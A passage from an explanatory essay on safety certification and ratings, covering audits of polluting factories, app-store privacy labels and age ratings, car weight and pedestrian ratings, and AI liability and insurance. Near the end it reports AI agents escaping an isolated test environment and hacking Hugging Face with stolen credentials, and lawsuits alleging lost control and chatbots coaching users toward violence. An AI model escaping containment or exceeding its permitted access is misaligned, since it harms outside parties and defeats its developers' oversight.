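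Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the pollution limit when it did not. Many auditors worked under both sets of rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the trial. They already knew how to measure pollution but had good reasons not to report it under the usual rules, so the improvement came from changing those rules rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

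The factories then cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator mainly reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme polluters. Unlike the TRUSTe and Delve cases, this one provides direct evidence that better certification reduced harm.

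The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. They probably depended on each other. Random assignment and the common pool removed the reward for a false report, because a factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor or hold back the fee. But auditors could still have saved effort by inventing plausible figures instead of visiting the chimney. The re-checks made that risky, and the bonus gave auditors a reason to be accurate as well as impartial.

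BBBOnLine's members paid it directly, and it still seems to have done better than TRUSTe, so payment by the seller does not always ruin a seal. In both its case and the trial, someone other than the applicant checked the applicant's behaviour. The AICPA's reviewers also re-check auditors, but mostly by reading their files. The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself, which catches auditors who report wrong figures in perfect paperwork.

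The trial also depended on two conditions that most seals lack. First, the factories had to be audited, so they could not avoid stricter auditors by dropping the audit or switching to a competing scheme. A website that disliked BBBOnLine's questions could apply to TRUSTe instead. Second, the reports went to a regulator who could punish a factory, whereas customers may not read a report at all.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audits. Private buyers could copy parts of the system without a law. A group of supermarkets could pay into a common pool, assign auditors to suppliers and refuse to buy from any supplier that would not take part. Large customers could in principle do the same with audits of AI companies. Each supermarket would lose some cheap suppliers, though, and a rival outside the pool could buy from them instead.

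## App-store labels for privacy and children

Each app's page in Apple's and Google's stores has a privacy label, which lists the data the app collects, and an age rating, which helps parents decide whether a child may have it. Both start with a form the developer fills in. Most app developers deal with no certifier, unlike websites, which had to pay one for a privacy seal. The developers' answers are still easier to check than many safety claims, because researchers can run an app and record what it sends over the internet.

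### From a form to a label

Apple has required privacy labels on new and updated apps since December 2020, and Google introduced its own version in 2022. On Apple's form, a developer whose app collects nothing chooses "Data Not Collected". Other developers list the kinds of data their apps collect, such as precise location or email addresses, and the purpose of each. They also state whether they link the data to the user's identity or use it for tracking. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner company can keep accessing it for some time. Apple says it has not verified the answers.

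Apple bases an app's age rating on the developer's answers about how often the app contains things like violence or swearing. According to Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, gambling is rated 18+, while horror is rated 9+ if infrequent and 13+ if frequent, which the developer decides. Google Play uses a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, and regional rating boards issue ratings based on the answers. Subsplash, a company that makes apps for other organisations, tells its customers that Google's first rating is temporary and that an outside agency then reviews it.

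Apple reviews apps before it lets them into the store. In *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices from autumn 2026, the company says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems in the previous year. It also admits that some developers hide harmful features until their apps have passed review.

Developers can lose customers by answering either form honestly. Garg and colleagues found that demand for an app falls when its privacy label discloses that it collects sensitive data. A higher age rating shrinks an app's audience because parental controls block apps by rating. If a parent has set a limit of 9+, a game with frequent horror is available to the child only if its developer ticks "infrequent". A false answer takes no more work than a true one, so the forms meet Spence's condition only if developers expect someone to catch and punish them for lying.

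### Apps that claim to collect nothing

In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023) compared the labels of 474,669 iPhone apps with the apps' privacy policies. They trained a language model on policies that law students had annotated, then used it to classify the data collection described in each app's policy.

Of the apps, 172,924 were labeled "Data Not Collected", but 97% of those had privacy policies indicating that they did collect data. Among paid apps, 4% declared on their labels that they collected data linked to users, while 75% had policies describing such collection. Policies for 212,121 apps mentioned collecting browsing history linked to users, but only 658 of those apps listed it on their labels.

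The label still carried some information. By the study's counts, 76% of the apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had policies that described collecting data linked to users, compared with 88% of the other apps. (The study's text gives 84% for the first group, but that figure is based on more apps than the group contains.) If the policies are accurate, the label passes Edelman's test, which TRUSTe's seal failed, but a customer who relies on it will usually be wrong.

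However, a privacy policy doesn't reliably show what an app does. Companies have a legal reason to write policies broadly, because they risk much more by leaving out data they collect than by mentioning data they don't. One policy often covers a company's website and all its apps, and about 65% of the apps seemed to have policies based on templates. A label could therefore be accurate even if it appears to contradict the developer's policy.

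Other weaknesses could have made the study miss some data collection. Many policies refer readers to the separate policies of advertising companies, which Ali and colleagues did not analyse. Their model also processed each paragraph separately and was trained on policies written before today's privacy laws. The 97% is good evidence that labels and policies disagree, but it is not an estimate of how many developers gave false answers.

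### Watching what apps send

Kollnig and colleagues examined the code and internet traffic of 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps that claimed to collect no data, 80% contained at least one tracking library. A library is ready-made code that a developer adds to an app, for example to show adverts or count users. An app can contain a tracking library without sending anything through it, so this result does not prove that any label was false.

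In *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data leaving the phone with the apps' privacy labels. About two thirds of the apps (3,423) broke Apple's labelling rules. Most of those apps sent data that their labels left out, often user IDs, device IDs or location. Others declared the data but gave the wrong purpose or only some of the purposes.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of labels with privacy policies, but the apps were not a random sample. Xiao and colleagues chose them partly because the apps could access sensitive data or had labels that disagreed with their policies, so the share of wrong labels in the whole store is probably lower than two thirds.

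Developers also give contradictory labels to the same app. *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) matched about 100,000 apps that had labels in both Apple's and Google's stores. For 22% of them, the developer declared in one store that the app collected data and in the other that it did not. At least 60% had labels that differed in some way, if only in the purpose given for one kind of data. The developer of KineMaster, a video editor with more than 400 million downloads from Google Play, declared there that the app collected no data, but declared in Apple's store that it collected location and identifiers.

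Some apps may really behave differently on the two systems because they use different libraries, but Khandelwal and colleagues doubt that this explains so many mismatches.

### Mistakes and lies

A developer who leaves location off a label may be hiding the collection or may not know about it. Other companies' code libraries do much of the collecting, and developers rely on those companies to explain what the code does. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides these companies had written to help developers fill in Apple's form and found that 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. Flurry, which sells software for analysing how people use apps, collected precise location from 76 of the apps the researchers tested but did not tell developers in its guide to declare location.

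Other mistakes are hard to explain as attempts to attract customers. Some Android developers declared that their apps collected precise location, although the apps had never asked for permission to read it. One developer told Khandelwal and colleagues about trying different answers on Google's form. Others corrected their labels after the researchers asked about them, which suggests that developers might fix some labels if the store asked.

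Incentives still matter when developers mislabel their apps out of confusion. If a label exaggerates what an app collects, the developer may lose customers and so has a reason to find the mistake. An omission does the developer no harm unless somebody checks, so innocent omissions will tend to survive longer, and labels can become too flattering even if few developers set out to lie.

Apple could catch many of these mistakes. Ali and colleagues suggest that Apple compare each label with the privacy policy during app review and ask the developer about any mismatch. Testing the app's network traffic would be more reliable, but it would take longer and still miss data that an app sends only under unusual conditions.

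### Children's apps with a certificate

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires apps to get verifiable parental consent before collecting most kinds of personal information from children under 13. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 popular free Android apps whose developers had agreed to obey COPPA to join Google's programme for family apps.

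Researchers ran each app for ten minutes while a program called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random. The phone recorded which data the app read and where it sent it. Random taps cannot provide a parent's consent, so any app that sent personal information during the test did so without it.

About 57% of the apps potentially broke the law. Two fifths sent identifiers or other sensitive information at least once without the standard encryption. Reyes and colleagues say "potentially" because COPPA has exemptions that an automatic test cannot assess. But the Monkey missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found in a trial, so some apps may have sent more than the test recorded.

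COPPA also lets approved organisations certify apps. Certification leaves a developer less directly exposed to FTC enforcement, which makes it attractive to developers with violations to hide. Reyes and colleagues found 237 apps certified by seven organisations and compared them with the full set.

| What the app did during the test | Certified apps | All apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details | 10.1% | 4.8% |
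| Sent identifiers to services that ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

The first row depends heavily on one certifier, TRUSTe. It had certified only 24 of the apps, but 10 of them were among the 24 certified apps that sent location or contact details. Without TRUSTe's apps, the share of certified apps that sent these details falls to 6.6%, close to the share for all apps. There is no sign that certified apps protected children's privacy better, though it would be unfair to conclude that every certifier made things worse.

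As with the privacy labels, some of the failures look like carelessness. Developers could mark an app as made for children so that Facebook would limit tracking. The game company Libii set that marker to "true" in one princess game and "false" in another. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many violations are unintentional, but they note that adverts based on tracking earn developers more money. Google was already running tests on apps submitted to its store, so it could probably have found many of the same problems.

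### When a rating does not keep a child out

Age ratings can fail because the rating is too low or because the store lets a child ignore it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Reviewing the Enforcement of App Age Ratings* (2022) found both problems. The Centre's staff set up accounts for children aged 11 and 13 in Apple's App Store and on Google Play. Apple let the 13-year-old's account download apps rated 17+ after staff tapped a box confirming that the user was at least 17, even though the account listed the user's age as 13. When staff searched Google Play for a social app from the 11-year-old's account, the store also suggested a dating app for threesomes.

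The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group's research arm, had reported a similar weakness a year earlier. According to MacRumors' *Watchdog Investigation Finds 'Major Weaknesses' in Apple's App Store Child Safety Measures* (2021), the project tested 75 adult apps with the account of an invented 14-year-old and could easily get round the age limits. All 75 were correctly rated 17+, so an outside examiner who checked only the ratings would have found nothing wrong.

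Two other campaign groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, looked for age ratings that were too low. They worked with a researcher who reviewed about 800 apps in 24 hours at the end of 2024. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* reports that they flagged more than 200 apps rated 4+, 9+ or 12+. These included 24 sexual games, 9 apps for chatting with strangers and 75 apps about beauty, body image or weight loss. People had downloaded the flagged apps more than 550 million times, though nobody knows how many of those people were children.

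The groups picked categories they considered risky, so the review does not show that a quarter of all children's apps are unsuitable. They also used their own definition of "risky". Some flagged apps, such as sexual games that children could download, probably broke Apple's rules. But Apple's rating table for older systems has no entry for general diet or wellness advice, so a weight-loss app could have been harmful to a ten-year-old and still correctly rated under Apple's rules.

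Apple replied that it takes immediate action when an app's rating does not match its content. It also pointed to its parental controls and the stricter review it gives apps designed for children. But according to Digital Trends, the campaigners found that Apple accepts no legal responsibility for the ratings' accuracy.

A third kind of check compares an app's rating with the developer's terms of service. In 2025, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and the Good Law Project complained to the British competition authority about hundreds of high-earning apps whose terms set a higher minimum age than their store ratings. 5Rights Foundation's *Apple and Google expose children to data privacy breaches* (2025) gives the example of Candy Crush Saga, which was rated 4+ in Apple's store and 3 in Google's.

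A mismatch like this helps the company, which can advertise to a wide audience while its terms exclude some of the children who play. It does not prove that the game's content is unsuitable, since a company may set a minimum age because of how it handles data. Apple now tells developers to raise an app's rating if their terms require a higher minimum age.

### Apple's new ratings

In 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and kept 4+ and 9+. It first converted existing ratings automatically, using answers developers had already given. MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* reports that developers then had until January 31, 2026 to answer new questions about violence, health content, app features and parental controls. Those who missed the deadline could not submit updates until they answered. This penalty has little effect on developers who have stopped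 updating an app, even if children can still download it.

The new questions fill some gaps. For example, apps that give advice on diet and exercise are now rated at least 9+. Finer ratings also let parents treat a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differently. But the ratings are still "based on information provided by developers" (Apple, 2025), and more ratings mean more cut-offs that a developer can stay just below.

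Apple has also stopped showing apps rated above a parent's limit in the main sections of the child's app store, and its default protections for users aged 13 to 17 now use the new ratings. Repeating the Canadian test would show whether a 13-year-old can still claim to be 17 after these changes. These changes can't help when an app's rating is too low, because the controls will treat the app as suitable.

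Changing one app's rating can affect many families at once. In a letter to Apple's chief executive, US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited a report that YouTube's rating in Apple's store had dropped from 17+ to 12+ in early 2024 without a clear explanation. Parents who had relied on the 17+ limit to block YouTube would have found that it no longer did.

Ossoff sent the letter on July 30, 2026, and began a similar inquiry with Google. He asked Apple how it checks developers' answers, how many staff work on age ratings, and how many complaints about wrong ratings it had received in the past year. He also asked how Apple measures whether the ratings work and what the 2026 changes have achieved.

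### AI companions

AI companion apps let users chat with an artificial character, sometimes as a romantic partner. The campaign site Defend Young Minds reports that the 2024 review found one, Debra AI Girlfriend Simulator, rated 4+. Apple has since told developers to count AI assistants and chatbots when they report what their apps contain, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*.

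Since November 16, 2026, Apple has also asked directly on its form about virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content. Any app with one gets a rating of at least 18+. Developers must answer by January 12, 2027, so a companion app may keep a lower rating until then.

The new rule is clear about an app sold as an AI girlfriend but less clear about a companion sold as a friend, which may turn romantic if the user steers it that way. Unlike a film classifier, who can watch the whole film, a developer cannot read in advance every conversation that an AI model might have. The developer has to predict how the model will behave, and has a commercial reason to be optimistic. To check that prediction, Apple would have to test the companion in long conversations, including some with a tester who behaves like a lonely teenager.

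### Laws on app stores and age

COPPA puts its duties on the companies that run children's apps and exempts stores that merely distribute them. But in 2025, Utah and Texas passed laws that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Apple argues that families can get suitable apps without its store collecting sensitive data about every user, including people who only want a weather forecast.

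An age check could stop a 13-year-old from claiming to be 17, but it would not correct a wrong app rating. Parents who have to approve a download may rely on that rating, and the law could then produce many recorded consents to unsuitable apps.

Other countries regulate the rating itself. Apple's rules show how differently these countries treat loot boxes, which give players random virtual items, and simulated gambling, in which players bet without real money.

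| Where the app is on sale | Loot boxes | Infrequent simulated gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries | 9+ | 13+ |
| Australia | 16+ | 18+ |
| Brazil | 18+ | 12+ |
| South Korea | All ages | 12+ |
| Vietnam | 12+ | 16+ |

Australia is stricter about simulated gambling, while Brazil is stricter about loot boxes. Age ratings, unlike crash ratings, mostly reflect what a government or company considers suitable, so an accurate rating may still be a poor guide to harm.

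Compulsory ratings also need enforcement. About a year after Australia's rules on these features took effect, researchers at the University of Sydney (2025) examined the 31 highest-earning mobile games there. Only one had the same age rating in both stores, its privacy policy and its terms of service. More than half displayed four different ratings.

### Whether children come to less harm

None of this research shows that app ratings or certificates have reduced harm to children. The campaign groups counted unsuitable apps, and Reyes and colleagues recorded personal information leaving phones. Sending a child's location to an advertiser without permission is certainly a risk and arguably a harm in itself. But the researchers did not follow the children who used the apps, so they could not compare how often children using well-rated and badly rated apps met a predator or developed an eating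 disorder.

Official reports of abuse are hard to use for testing app age ratings. A US law passed in 2024 requires websites and social media platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement to a national centre. *Sen. Ossoff Launches Inquiry into App Store Age Ratings*, from Sen. Jon Ossoff's office, says that trafficking reports have since risen by 952% and enticement reports by 77%. Much of that increase may come from the duty to report, so the totals do not show whether children are in more danger or less. If each report named the app involved and its rating at the time, researchers could check whether apps rated 4+ appear in fewer cases per child user than apps rated 13+.

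## When the people at risk are not the customers

Diners read a hygiene grade to avoid falling ill, and parents check an app's age rating to protect their own children. Buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so harm to third parties can stay high even if every safety claim is accurate and every buyer understands it.

Suppose a safety measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm, $10 million of it to a company's customers and $90 million to other people. Fully informed customers who think only of themselves would pay up to $10 million more for the safer product. If the measure costs $8 million, the company can make a profit by adopting it. If it costs $30 million, it would still prevent more than three times its cost in harm, but the company would lose at least $20 million. Better information wouldn't change this, because these customers are already fully informed.

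Some customers care about strangers, but they would have to give harm to others about 22% of the weight they give harm to themselves for the $30 million measure to pay for itself.

### The vehicle arms race

Customers may even pay for safety that endangers other people, as when they buy a heavier car for protection. Duong and Scott cite a 2014 study by Anderson and Auffhammer, which estimated that in a collision, an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of death in the other by 47%. Duong and Scott's own estimate, from Texas crashes, is 31%. They suggest it is lower because the cars in their data are newer and safer than those in the 2014 study, where the average car was a 1992 model.

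The economist Michelle White argued in 2004 that this leads to an arms race, in which drivers buy heavier cars to protect themselves from other people's heavy cars. Duong and Scott's estimates illustrate the problem, though they assume that extra weight helps one car as much as it hurts the other. If about 110 in every 100,000 collisions kill someone in a given car when both cars weigh the same, the risks are roughly as follows.

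| Deadly collisions per 100,000 for the driver's own car | Other car is light | Other car is 1,000 pounds heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Driver buys a light car | 110 | 144 |
| Driver buys a car 1,000 pounds heavier | 76 | 110 |

Buying the heavier car lowers a driver's own risk whatever the other driver does. But if both drivers buy one, they are back at 110 and have paid for more metal and fuel. People who have not bought a heavier car, such as pedestrians and the drivers of older small cars, are worse off.

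Buyers seem to treat size as a safety feature, but Duong and Scott note that there is very little direct evidence that buyers respond to one another's cars in this way. People also buy large cars for the space, and sales records don't show which reason mattered.

### What would happen if ratings counted weight

American crash ratings leave out the advantage of weight. Hitting a fixed barrier puts roughly the same forces on a car as colliding with another car of its own weight, so a small car can score as well as a large one. NHTSA tells buyers to compare its overall scores only between vehicles of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. Including weight in the rating would give buyers a better idea of their chances in a real crash.

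Duong and Scott worked out how buyers might respond to such a rating. By their estimates, an extra 1,000 pounds reduces a driver's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, nearly twice the 0.018 points or so from a Top Safety Pick, which raises demand by about 11%. If buyers valued the same reduction in risk equally when it came from weight, an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand through the rating by

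0.11 × 0.00034/0.00018 ≈ 0.21,

or about 20%.

This effect would grow as other cars got heavier. It would be about 20% when the average car weighed 3,800 pounds, roughly the weight of a Ford Escape, and about 25% at 4,300 pounds, roughly the weight of a Ford Explorer. Duong and Scott calculate that buyers would add about 7 pounds to their own cars for every 100 pounds added to the average. Those 7 pounds would lead to another half a pound, and so on, so the weight gain would eventually stop, with the average car almost 300 pounds heavier.

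If every car gained the same weight, the effects on deaths in two-car collisions would roughly cancel out. But Americans replace only about 5.6% of their cars each year, so new cars would be heavier than most of the cars around them. A car bought under the new ratings would stay heavier than the average car on the road for about 17 years. Duong and Scott put the cost of the extra deaths at about $213 million a year. At their value of $10.7 million per life, that is about 20 deaths a year, mostly among people in older, lighter cars.

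These figures are rough because they depend on the uncertain estimate of the award's effect on demand and on Duong and Scott's assumption that carmakers would keep offering heavier models. Different assumptions about how quickly people replace their cars give costs from $174 million to $363 million a year. The calculation also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from the added weight of cars. A rating that told buyers more about their own risk could make the roads more dangerous for everyone else, though the direction of this effect is more convincing than its size.

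Leaving weight out of the ratings avoids giving buyers another reason to choose a heavy car, but it does not end the arms race, since they can see for themselves that a car is large.

### A rating that counts people outside the car

A rating can also encourage carmakers to protect people outside the car. Since 1997, Euro NCAP has tested what happens when a car hits a pedestrian's head, upper leg and lower leg. Cars can score up to 36 points. Until 2008, Euro NCAP converted these points into a separate pedestrian rating, with one star for up to 9 points and two for 10 to 18.

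In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared the scores with Swedish police and hospital records. They studied 488 pedestrians hit by the fronts of tested cars between 2003 and 2010, on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. From each person's injuries, they estimated the risk of death or of permanent impairment at three levels of severity. On this scale, losing a foot counts as a 9% impairment.

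| Outcome | Average risk, one-star cars | Average risk, two-star cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or impairment of at least 1% | 48.6% | 40.5% | 17% |
| Death or impairment of at least 5% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 26% |
| Death or impairment of at least 10% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 38% |

The difference was largest for the worst injuries. Only 13 of the pedestrians were hit by cars with more than 18 points, so Strandroth and colleagues could not tell whether the best scores gave more protection. They found no significant benefit on roads with higher speed limits, but they had only 73 cases from those roads. An earlier study of police records from Britain, France and Germany had found no link between cars' star ratings and pedestrians' injuries. The Swedish study also had hospital diagnoses, so it could measure lasting harm better than a study using police records alone.

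At first, carmakers seem to have paid little attention to the pedestrian test. In 1997, 70% of cars got two stars and the rest got one, which Strandroth and colleagues took as a sign that the scores were due more to coincidence than to engineering. In 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of a car's overall rating. The average score rose from 16.8 that year to 19.1 the next, and Euro NCAP planned to require at least 21 points for five stars from 2012. European law had also begun to require pedestrian protection in 2005, so the ratings probably do not explain all of the improvement.

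Combining the occupant and pedestrian scores lets a carmaker earn money from protecting pedestrians even if its customers care only about themselves. Suppose a five-star rating brings a carmaker $40 million in extra profit, before the cost of earning it. Protecting the people in the car well enough costs $25 million, and a front that is gentler on pedestrians costs $10 million. If the pedestrian rating is separate and buyers ignore it, the carmaker has no commercial reason to change the front. If five stars require both, it can spend $35 million to earn $40 million.

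The requirement has to be a minimum, because if the carmaker could make up for missing pedestrian points with cheaper points elsewhere, it might leave the front as it was. Buyers will also pay only so much for stars. If the gentler front cost $20 million, the full cost would be $45 million, and the carmaker would do better to give up the fifth star. It might then cut back on protecting the people in the car too. Buyers might also pay less for five stars if they learned that some of the points were for protecting other people.

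### Who gets hurt when AI goes wrong

Trout makes a similar distinction for AI between product accidents, which harm customers, and non-product accidents, which harm anyone else. It is a product accident when a user follows a chatbot's bad advice, and a non-product accident when a model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work.

Customers who understand the risk of a product accident will pay less for the product or buy another one, so the market gives sellers some of the incentive to make products safer that the law would otherwise have to provide. Customers have no such reason to respond to the risk of a non-product accident. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of AI harm, including deliberate misuse, which Trout does not count as an accident.

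| Harm | Who gets hurt | How much customers would pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Mainly the user, but also the user's own clients or patients | A lot, if they can tell good advice from bad |
| Data leak | The customer, and people whose data the customer holds | A fair amount, especially if those people can sue the customer |
| Cyberattack | Often organisations that never used the model | Little, unless they expect to be the target |
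| Misuse that starts a pandemic | Potentially anyone | Almost nothing |

The pandemic in the last row would endanger customers too, but they can't protect themselves by switching companies. A safer car protects the person who buys it, but someone who moves to a more careful AI company can still die in a pandemic that the careless company's model helped start, because that model remains available to everyone else. Even customers who care deeply about the danger may reasonably decide that cancelling one subscription won't change it.

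Companies sometimes protect people who aren't their customers even when customers don't demand it. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Customer demand doesn't easily explain this, since most customers have no use for such safeguards. The companies may have been worried about the law, their reputations or the harm itself.

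Competition can weaken these other motives. According to Trout, safety research tends to cost a lot upfront, and rivals can often use the results, so each company has a reason to let another pay for it. AI companies also share a reputation. Trout warns of an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. Such an accident could damage every AI company, but the company deciding how much to spend on prevention would bear only part of the damage.

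### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

Liability law can make a company pay people who never bought anything from it. In the example of the $30 million safety measure, the company would lose money by adopting it because $90 million of the expected harm fell on outsiders. If those outsiders could always recover their losses in court, the company would gain by adopting the measure at any cost below $100 million. If they recovered only a third, it would still gain at any cost below $40 million.

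Victims may recover much less than that after an AI disaster. They would have to find out which model was involved and persuade a court that its maker was responsible. The company may also be unable to pay. Suppose the $90 million of expected harm comes from a 1% chance of a $9 billion disaster, but the company has only $2 billion. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $20 million. Along with the $10 million customers would pay, this gives it a reason to spend up to $30 million, even if the courts work perfectly.

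Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Trout reports strong evidence that this is a problem in cases of environmental damage, but finds little sign of it at the major AI developers, which may have enough money to pay for most accidents. A pandemic, though, could cost far more than any company owns. Companies may also expect the government to rescue them or compensate the victims after a disaster of that size.

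### What an insurer can do

Insurance could make a company pay now for the risk of an unlikely future disaster. An insurer that can see the company has made its models safer can charge it a lower premium. Trout argues that a judgment-proof company won't usually buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Governments would have to require it.

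Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else will pay for an accident. Insurers try to prevent this by making companies pay part of each claim, checking their safety practices or refusing to cover them. Insurers can also do research that no single customer would fund. Car insurers did this through IIHS, whose headlight ratings Trout cites. A carmaker gains little from headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers, but insurers that cover many of those drivers save money when fewer of them crash.

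Insurers do not always improve safety. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win business, and encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer covering AI risks that gave discounts for paperwork could end up paying for superficial safety work, just as a careless buyer does. To do better, it would need a reliable way to audit AI models.

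Business customers already effectively require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance. Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by false answers or copyright violations, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Standard policies exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for a single event. An insurer with a limit of $5 million per claim, for example, would pay at most $5 million for one data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits.

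Insurers also have few past AI disasters from which to estimate the chance of the next one. They usually charge more for very uncertain risks, which gives companies another reason not to buy cover. And an attacker cannot insure a deliberate attack. Insurance could give an AI company a reason to guard against such misuse only if the law held the company liable for failing to stop it and the insurer agreed to cover that liability.

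Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by buying cover only from an insurer it alone owns. A shared insurer could pay for safety research regardless of which developer gained an advantage. But Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the requirement could bring business to his industry, though his employer did not fund the article. He accepts that insurance may increase harm when insurers do little to make their customers more careful. The proposal also depends on an insurer being able to judge dangers that the developers find hard to measure.

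### California's case against OpenAI

Trout's example of a catastrophic non-product accident is a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

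California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's case for making OpenAI pay resembles the economic argument about third-party harm. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have "to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

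The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. If that is true, even an accurate rating of the products on sale would have missed the danger, because customers could have been safe with the model they were using while a different model attacked somebody else.

California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI is about danger to the public, whether or not the people at risk ever used ChatGPT. Its claim under the Unfair Competition Law is partly about OpenAI's safety promises, which the state calls deceptive. A ruling on those promises alone could make OpenAI more careful about what it says without making its experiments safer.

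The penalties in California's lawsuit against OpenAI may matter less than the state's other demands. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawsuit asks for $2,500 per violation and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones.

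OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its own technical report and an independent one. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. That may be a fair objection to suing only one company. But if every lab has the problem, customers who object to it have no clearly safer company to switch to, and no lab has much reason to mention it in its advertising, just as egg producers have little reason to advertise that eggs contain cholesterol.

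At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June, and its Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing the chatbot to children while concealing serious risks. Users who believe such claims can at least stop using the product, and parents can keep their children away from it. But some of the lawsuits also allege that ChatGPT coached users to hurt or kill other people. Those victims, like Hugging Face, had no say in whether anyone used the model.

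No court has yet decided whether California's allegations are true. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An insurer pricing the same risk would need those details too.

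## What customers reward in AI products

Customers have little selfish reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but in late February 2026 many Americans deleted ChatGPT over a military contract that did not change the app on their phones.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The dispute began when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". He said the Pentagon would otherwise end Anthropic's contract and label the company a national security risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology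 within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million.

The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an article for the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. People removed the app nearly four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, but the figure does not show what share of users left. If one user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, for example, a 295% rise would bring that to about four in 1,000. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. On the same assumption, ChatGPT would have lost an extra eight users in 1,000 over those four days.

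Some of those people may have kept using the ChatGPT website. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Lee puts it only 2% below the previous week, so an ordinary weekend lull may explain much of the drop. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on Monday.

The boycott's organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that they counted people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website. Even if all 1.5 million had quit ChatGPT, they would have been about one in 600 of its 900 million weekly users.

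Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. That ranking reflects new downloads, so an app with a small audience can reach the top after a good week. At the time, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT regained first place within about two weeks, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash "short-lived".

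ChatGPT also kept growing. It passed 1 billion weekly users later in 2026, and Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports more than 1.1 billion monthly users in June. Its market share fell from above 50% in January to 46.4% at the end of May, according to Sensor Tower figures relayed by Digital Today, but users had started moving to rivals long before the boycott. By another company's measure, ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Over the same year, Fortune (2026) reports, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

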